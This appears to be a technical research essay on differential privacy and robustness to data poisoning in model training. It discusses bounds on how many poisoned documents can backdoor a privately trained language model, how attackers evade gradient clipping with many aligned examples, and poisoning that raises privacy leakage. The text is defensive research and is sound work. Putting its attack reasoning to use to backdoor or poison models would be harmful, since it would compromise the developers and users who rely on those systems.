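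A backdoor with a random trigger might have a p far below one in a million, but δ then weakens the guarantee. With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, Ma and colleagues' bound for δ above zero stops limiting the attacker at 13 poisoned sequences, even if p is zero.

To keep the factor for 250 documents down to 10, ε would have to be about 0.009. By the noise-floor formula, lowering ε from 2 to that level requires about 217 times as much noise, or 217 times as many contributors. The developer would therefore need a much stricter privacy budget to protect against poisoning.

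Ma and colleagues also attacked small private regression models. In one experiment, with ε = 0.1 and 317 data points, the attacker tried to move the model's parameters close to a chosen target. Half the squared distance from the target averaged 3.43 when the attacker altered 10 points and 1.20 when the attacker altered all of them. The theorem allows a distance of almost zero in the second case. Ma and colleagues leave open whether private models resist poisoning better than the theorem guarantees or the attacks were too weak.

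### What clipping and noise do in practice

DP-SGD might stop attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), using small models that classified shopping records and images. They found that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, at least early in training, so clipping should reduce the poisoned examples' effect.

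Clipping worked well against a single poisoned example. On the shopping records, an attacker trying to get one particular record misclassified succeeded 46.6% of the time without clipping and 9.3% with tight clipping, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the success rate fell from 50% to 21%, but clipping alone reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

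An attacker with several poisoned examples could get around clipping, because many short gradients can add up to one long one. On the shopping records, such attacks still succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping level, although the average number of poisoned examples needed rose from about one to more than five. Adding enough noise cut the success rate to 7%, but the model then lost three quarters of its accuracy.

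A rough calculation for VaultGemma gives a similar result, assuming each planted document fits into one sequence that enters about four batches during training. The document can push the model in a given direction by at most C/B in each of those updates, where C is the clipping threshold and B is the batch size. The noise in that direction is 0.614 · C/B per update and accumulates to about 194 · C/B over 100,000 updates. One document can therefore contribute about 2% as much as the noise, but 250 documents that all push the same way can contribute about 1,000 · C/B, or five times as much as the noise.

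This estimate ignores changes in the learning rate and the details of Google's optimiser, and it assumes that the attacker can align the gradients perfectly. If only a tenth of each gradient pointed in the useful direction, the combined push would be about half as large as the noise, and the backdoor might fail. Private pretraining could therefore raise the number of documents an attacker needs, although the formal guarantee does not ensure this.

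### Turning a robust method into a private one

A developer can also start with a robust estimator and make it private. Two groups independently found a general way to do this, described in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023).

Suppose 1,001 people each report a number between 0 and 1. The numbers are spread evenly, so the median is 0.50. To publish the median privately, the method works like this:

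1. List the possible answers, such as 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00.
2. Give each answer a score, which is the smallest number of people whose data would have to change for the median to take that value. The true median scores 0. About ten people's numbers lie between 0.50 and 0.51, so 0.51 scores about 10, and 0.60 scores about 100.
3. Choose an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−ε · score/2). At ε = 1, the method picks 0.50 almost 99% of the time, and 0.51 is about 150 times less likely.

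The result is private because changing one person's number changes every score by at most 1. Each answer's weight and the total of all the weights then change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An answer's probability is its weight divided by that total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The result is accurate only because the median is robust. If the method used the average instead and people could report any number, one person could move it anywhere. Every answer would therefore score at most 1, and the method would choose almost at random.

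With more dimensions, there are far more wrong answers to choose from, so each of them needs a higher score to remain unlikely. Asi and colleagues show that the private estimate has at most four times the robust estimator's error if the robust estimator can tolerate changes to about

2 · (d · ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / ε

data points. Here d is the number of dimensions, R is the largest possible size of an answer, α₀ is the precision of the final answer, and β is the acceptable chance of failure. At ε = 1, with R/α₀ = 100 and β = 1%, that is about 19 data points for a single number and about 9,200 for 1,000 dimensions.

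### How much the combination costs

The conversion also works in reverse. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) derives this from group privacy, the same rule that gives Ma and colleagues' bound.

For estimates of a single number, privacy and robustness to poisoning are closely linked. Asi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the smallest error any private method can achieve with n data points is about the same as the smallest error any method can achieve when an attacker corrupts roughly log(n)/ε of them. Accepting the error that one protection requires therefore also provides a matching amount of the other. When the estimate has d dimensions, the two errors can differ by a factor of about d.

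Hopkins and colleagues give a method that is private and robust at once for averages in many dimensions. Suppose honest data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and attackers corrupt a fraction η of the samples. The error is about α + η if the number of samples is at least about

d/α² + d/(αε) + d · log R/ε,

ignoring constants and other logarithms. Any method needs the d/α² samples, even without privacy or attackers. With 1,000 dimensions, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, that is 100,000 samples, and privacy adds about 17,000 more. Poisoning adds an error of about η. The developer pays for both protections, but the formula contains no further charge for combining them.

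The general conversion doesn't always give the best private method. To keep the error in every coordinate below α, it needs about d/(αε) samples for privacy, while a closer analysis replaces that term with ones that grow only as d^(2/3) and √d.

### Why this doesn't yet train neural networks

Scoring a candidate model would require finding the smallest change to the training data that makes robust training produce that model, and there are far too many candidates to score one by one. For some problems, such as estimating the average and covariance of bell-curve data, Hopkins and colleagues replace this search with a calculation that finishes in a reasonable time. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) applies both the slow and fast versions of the method to another statistical problem. Training a neural network is much harder than any of these problems.

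Unlimited computing power wouldn't be enough either. For a billion-parameter model with ε = 1 and R/α₀ = 1,000, Asi and colleagues' formula requires a training method that tolerates changes to about 14 billion items, which is more than the 12.7 billion sequences in VaultGemma's whole training set.

A trainer could instead compute each update with a private and robust average, but Hopkins and colleagues' sample-size formula would then apply to each batch. With a billion parameters and α = 0.1, the d/α² term alone comes to 100 billion examples per batch. The formula gives a sample size that is sufficient for worst-case guarantees, so a method that exploited the structure of real gradients might need far fewer examples.

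Adding a robust method to DP-SGD can also break the privacy guarantee. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out that robustness concerns well-behaved data with some outliers, while privacy must hold for every dataset and must hide ordinary people as well as outliers. If a trainer first removes documents that look unusual compared with the rest, one person's document could affect which others the trainer removes, but DP-SGD's noise hides only that document's own gradient. A filter that applies a fixed rule to each document on its own avoids this problem.

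### When contributors add their own noise

In the methods discussed so far, whoever combines the data can see it and adds noise only where necessary. If hospitals training a model together don't trust a central server with their patients' information, each can add noise to its own gradient before sending it, but this makes malicious gradients harder to recognise.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, analysed this arrangement. If no example's gradient is longer than G, each hospital uses batches of 100 records, and every update has ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.19G for each parameter. With a million parameters, the noise vector is about 194G long, while the honest gradient it is added to is at most G long. An attacker can therefore send a vector many times longer than any real gradient without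 standing out.

For one common robust rule, Guerraoui and colleagues could guarantee robustness only if the fraction of attackers was at most on the order of

b/(√d + b),

where b is the batch size and d is the number of parameters. Ignoring the constant, batches of 100 allow about 9% attackers for a million parameters and 1% for 100 million. They concluded that combining the two protections was impractical for large models.

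Four of the five researchers later reached a milder conclusion. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, say that the earlier analysis relied on an unnecessarily strict definition of robustness. They consider n contributors with m records each, of whom f are attackers. G now measures how much the honest contributors' average gradients differ. For strongly convex losses, they show that the lowest achievable error is about

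d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G².

The table shows what each part means for 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each, 10 attackers, a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and G = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is an estimate for a server that the hospitals trust, using Bassily and colleagues' formula for the cost of privacy:

| Part of the error | Cause | Hospitals add noise | Trusted server adds noise |
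|---|---|---|---|
| d/(ε²nm²) | Privacy alone | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) | Combining both protections | 0.0000001 | probably none |
| (f/n) · G² | Poisoning alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When each hospital adds privacy noise to its gradients, attackers can hide in that noise, which creates error beyond what privacy and poisoning cause separately. A good robust average has a squared error of about f/n times the variance in the most variable direction, and each hospital's noise adds about 1/(ε²m²) to that variance. If the server is trusted, the gradients arrive without noise that attackers could hide in. Hopkins and colleagues' formula for bell-curve data also has no combined error term, although that doesn't prove the same for hospitals with different kinds of patients. The error from poisoning alone remains in both cases because it comes from differences among the honest hospitals.

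Allouah and colleagues describe privacy and robustness as being at odds when the server is curious, but the combined cost is tiny in this example. It is f/d times the cost of privacy alone, so it matters less as models grow. (With these numbers, their proof that no method can do better requires ε below about 0.006. They say that a slightly weaker bound would avoid this condition.)

The larger difficulty is finding a practical method. If the server takes the median of each coordinate, the available guarantee multiplies the error from combining privacy and robustness by d, raising it from 0.0000001 to 0.1 in the example. Allouah and colleagues avoid that factor by finding the group of n − f contributors whose gradients vary least in their most variable direction, then averaging that group's gradients. With 100 hospitals and 10 attackers, the server would have to compare about 17 trillion groups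 at every update. They tested the method only in small experiments and acknowledge that it needs a version that takes less computation.

This conflict affects federated learning much more than language model pretraining. A developer who trains on web pages already has the text and can add the noise centrally, as Google did for VaultGemma.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

Attackers can also use poisoning to make models leak more about other people's training data, as *Truth Serum* (2022) found. Its experiments covered guessing unknown attributes of a person, extracting text from language models, and membership inference.

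An unprotected model's privacy can therefore depend on its resistance to poisoning. Tests on clean training data, such as the membership attacks by Hayes and colleagues, may understate what an attacker could learn after planting some text. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee holds even against an attacker who controls all the other training data. Poisoning might bring the actual leakage closer to the limit set by ε and δ, but can't push it past that limit.

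## How to tell a limit of principle from a limit of method

A utility gap alone doesn't show whether privacy itself lowered a model's accuracy or the trainer used a poor method. To separate the causes, fix the dataset and the privacy budget ε, and compare five accuracies:

- A₀ is the accuracy of the best model without privacy.
- A₁ is the best accuracy any private method could reach with unlimited computation.
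- A₂ is the best accuracy a private method could reach in a reasonable time.
- A₃ is the accuracy of today's method with only as much noise as an exact privacy calculation requires.
- A₄ is the accuracy of today's method with the extra noise that a looser calculation demands.

The measured gap is then

A₀ − A₄ = (A₀ − A₁) + (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃) + (A₃ − A₄).

The brackets are, in order, the loss no method could avoid, the loss only infeasible computation could avoid, the loss a better algorithm would recover, and the loss from loose accounting. Experiments can estimate A₀, A₃ and A₄, but the argument has lasted so long because nobody can measure A₁ or A₂ directly.

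### What evidence isolates each part

Only a proof about every possible method can show that a loss is unavoidable. Such a proof gives a minimum for the loss, A₀ − A₁, and the best private model so far gives a maximum, but the two can be far apart. For sorting images into ten classes at ε = 8, Feldman's argument about single examples gives a minimum of zero, because it sets no limit above ε ≈ 2.3.

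Whether a loss of accuracy is unavoidable also depends on the definition of privacy. Ertan and van Dijk attribute their noise limit to the assumption that an attacker sees every update, and write that the limit isn't inherent to DP-SGD itself.

To show that computation is the obstacle, we would need a method that works in principle and a reason to think no fast method can match it. Suppose a trainer lists 2^10,000 image classifiers without looking at the private data. The trainer counts each one's mistakes on 50,000 training images and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(−ε · mistakes/2). At ε = 8, the chosen classifier will probably make at most about 1,700 more mistakes than the best one on the list, or 3.5% of the images. If the list contains an accurate classifier, privacy reduces accuracy on the training images only slightly, but no computer could check the whole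 list. We would still need a proof that no faster method exists. Not knowing of one is weak evidence, as the 2016 advance in robust estimation showed.

The other two parts are easier to isolate. Researchers measure what a better algorithm recovers by changing the method while keeping the data, ε and the accounting fixed. They measure what better accounting recovers by recalculating ε without changing the training.

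### Private image classification

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) found that private deep learning did worse than a much older approach. Tramèr and Boneh passed each image through fixed, hand-designed filters that pick out shapes and textures, then privately trained a small model on the results. The filters don't depend on the training data, so they use none of the privacy budget. On the CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 3, this approach reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for a network privately trained on the raw pixels.

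The number of parameters didn't explain why the model with hand-made features did better than the ordinary network, since it also did better on two simpler image collections where it had more parameters. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the speed of learning. Noisy training needs small steps, and with small steps the ordinary network learned slowly even without the noise. They also added up to 500,000 similar photographs to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and found that the ordinary network needed about ten times as much private data to overtake the hand-made features.

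De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, then did better without hand-made features or more data. They started with a standard 40-layer network and changed its training one step at a time, always at ε = 8:

| Change | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.8% |
| Normalising each image's internal signals separately | 66.3% |
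| Batches of 4,096 images instead of 256 | 70.0% |
| Normalising the network's weights | 71.2% |
| Using 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over time | 79.7% |

None of these changes weakened the privacy guarantee. The altered copies, for example, don't weaken it because the trainer averages their gradients before clipping, so each original image still contributes only one clipped gradient. Someone who saw only the starting result might have blamed privacy for a 29-point loss caused by the training method.

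The next table compares results on the CIFAR-10 test images. The first row's figure for ε ≈ 8 comes from earlier work that used ε = 7.53.

| Private method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε ≈ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 2020 | – | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Hand-made features (Tramèr and Boneh) | 60.3% | 69.3% | – |
| Large network (De and colleagues) | 56.4% | 70.7% | 81.4% |
| Network that starts from artificial images, 2023 | 72.3% | about 80% | 85.3% |

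The last row is from Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*. They first trained a network on randomly generated images, which contain nobody's data, and then trained it privately on the real photographs. The first step added only 2.7 points when the later training had no noise, but 12.5 points with the noise for ε = 1.

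So Tramèr and Boneh were right that better features help, especially at small ε, where De and colleagues' network did worse than hand-made features. But Tramèr and Boneh's experiments couldn't show that better features or more data were necessary, because nobody had yet tried the other improvements.

*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) still lists Tang and colleagues' approach as the best on CIFAR-10 without pretraining on real images. A network of the same design trained without privacy gets more than 94%, about nine points higher. Noise accounts for around six of those points, since Tang and colleagues' method scores about 91% without it. Clipping and other differences from ordinary training account for the rest. There is no useful lower bound at ε = 8, so anywhere from none to all of the nine points could be unavoidable.

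Further improvements to the algorithm seem likely. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) uses public images to decide how to make the noise in successive updates partly cancel. In its experiments, this raised accuracy at ε = 8 from 64.0% to 69.9%; accuracy without privacy was 84.1%.

The accuracy gap is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, Tang and colleagues got 55.0% accuracy at ε = 8 and 71.7% without noise. Mokhtari and colleagues found that De and colleagues' improvements helped inconsistently on chest X-rays and mostly didn't help on photographs of retinas, so a method's gains on one dataset may not carry over to another.

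The retina results also show that the size of the gap depends on the comparison. The best private model scored 80.8 at ε = 8, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The same model without privacy scored 83.6, but the best non-private result that Mokhtari and colleagues cite is 95.1. The gap is therefore about 3 points if we measure how much privacy lowers this model's score, or about 14 if we measure how far private methods are behind the best available.

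### What better accounting has gained

The largest gain from accounting came in 2016, when Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant lowered the calculated ε for one example from 9.34 to 1.26. Later methods track the whole distribution of what each update might reveal. For the same example, approximating the total privacy loss with a bell curve, which is accurate over this many updates, gives ε ≈ 0.95.

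In De and colleagues' results, halving ε lowers accuracy by roughly 8 to 10 points, so the improvement from 1.26 to 0.95 would be equivalent to about 4 points of accuracy. The 2016 gain was much larger. If the same ratio applied to De and colleagues' network, claiming ε ≈ 9.3 under the older theorem would have required so much noise that accuracy would have been only about 60%, instead of more than 81%.

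There is little left to gain from tighter privacy accounting. Mokhtari and colleagues describe the newest calculations as exact, and attacks on DP-SGD have matched its proven ε when the attacker has all the powers that the proof allows. Mokhtari and colleagues also warn that a tighter calculation can make a new method look better when the training hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues used a newer calculation than De and colleagues, but accounting can't explain their gain of 12.5 points because the comparison was made at the same noise level.

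Some corrections would raise ε instead, such as accounting properly for shuffled batches. Most experiments also ignore the privacy lost by choosing settings through repeated training on the private data. Tramèr and Boneh think this loss would be hard to account for fully, because even the choice of network reflects years of experiments on the same photographs.

An apparent breakthrough may rest on a mistake in a proof. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, more than 10 points above Tang and colleagues' result. Their guarantee is weaker because it protects the images but not the labels, and it may also be wrong. They add noise to the network's outputs and argue that anything calculated from the noisy outputs is private. But the gradients also depend on the signals each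 image produces inside the network, and these receive no noise. Mokhtari and colleagues' public leaderboard sensibly marks every result as unverified until somebody has reproduced it and checked the proof.

### A lower bound for realistic text

For language models, the existing lower bounds use worst-case vectors, random bits or artificial groups of examples. A more relevant proof would start with measurements of real text, such as how often facts appear and how well other text predicts them. It would then find the smallest loss any private method could have on text with those properties.

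The most important missing number may be how often people need facts that appear in only one training sequence. If 5% of users' questions depended on such facts, and an ordinary model could answer them, privacy at ε = 2 would lower accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points, provided the answers were hard to guess. If only 0.1% of questions did, the loss would be at most 0.1 points.

A bound of several points that persisted as the data grew would favour El-Mhamdi and colleagues. A bound that shrank quickly would encourage the optimists, but they would also need a method that came close to it, since a small bound may only mean that the proof is weak. A single high bound wouldn't be conclusive either, because real text often repeats a fact in different words, and a mathematical description that left this out would make learning look harder than it is.

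### Matched pairs at several sizes

Researchers could also train private models of several sizes, each with a matched unprotected control, which VaultGemma lacks. A third model at each size, trained with clipping but no noise, would separate the effects of clipping from those of noise. Researchers should also compare each private model with the best unprotected model that the same amount of computation could produce.

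The number of people or sequences in the training data has to grow with the models, because scaling experiments have already shown that the performance of private training levels off when that number is fixed. If the accuracy gap between private and non-private training then approached zero, the optimists would be right about average accuracy. If the gap stayed above zero despite better methods and more computation, the case that privacy fundamentally limits accuracy would be much stronger.

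Testing a few model sizes may not be enough to distinguish these outcomes. Suppose the difference in loss is 0.40 at one billion parameters, 0.28 at four billion and 0.22 at 16 billion. A curve that levels off at 0.16 fits these numbers, and so does one that slowly falls to zero. At 64 billion parameters, the first curve gives 0.19 and the second 0.18, and random variation between training runs could easily hide a gap that small.

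McKenna and colleagues adjusted the measurements from their smaller models so that more noise never lowered the loss. That is reasonable for planning a training run, but a test of whether the gap is zero should use the unadjusted results.

The gap in a single pair could be misleadingly large because of bad settings, as it was at the start of De and colleagues' experiments. It could also be misleadingly small because the comparison model is weak, or because the guarantee covers individual sequences when people care about everything they have written.

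### Accuracy on rare facts

Average accuracy can hide the loss of rare knowledge, so researchers should report accuracy on rare facts separately. They could extend Ramesh and colleagues' test, which uses invented facts, to larger models and other private training methods, placing each fact in a known number of separate sequences.

This would help to separate a limit of principle from a limit of method. With 1,000 equally likely answers, ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the group privacy rule limits a private model's accuracy as follows:

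| Sequences containing the fact | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 or more | no limit |

If a model can't learn a fact from one sequence, the definition of privacy is enough to explain the failure. If it can't learn a fact from 100, this rule doesn't explain it, so the training method is a more likely cause. (A stricter bound might still exist for learning many facts at once.)

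If the number of sequences needed fell towards four as methods improved and batches grew, that would suggest that most of the loss comes from today's methods. If it stayed in the dozens or hundreds across many methods and sizes, the loss would look more permanent, although only a proof could rule out a better method. A single success might come from a fact that was easy to guess, and a single failure from too low a learning rate, so the experiment needs many facts and several training runs.

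### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues planted the same numbers of poisoned documents in the training data of models of different sizes, but those models had no special defence. The next step is to repeat the experiment with defended models, keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed as the models and their training data grow. Private training could be one of the defences, since it is unclear whether its clipping and noise would stop an attack using 250 documents. Researchers would have to compare each defended model with an undefended one and report both models' accuracy on ordinary prompts and on rare facts.

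A defence that stopped the attack at every model size with little loss of accuracy would show that security doesn't require a large loss. If stopping 250 poisoned documents reduced accuracy more as models grew, whatever the defence, that would support El-Mhamdi and colleagues' conclusion, though not their proof.

Failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence works unless there are many of them. If researchers trained three defended models for each combination of settings and an attack failed on all three, it could still work on up to 63% of training runs, at the 95% confidence level. For the failures to be good evidence, the attackers must also know the defence and have time to design text that gets around it. A successful attack proves only that one defence is inadequate, so the experiment should include defences that work in different ways.
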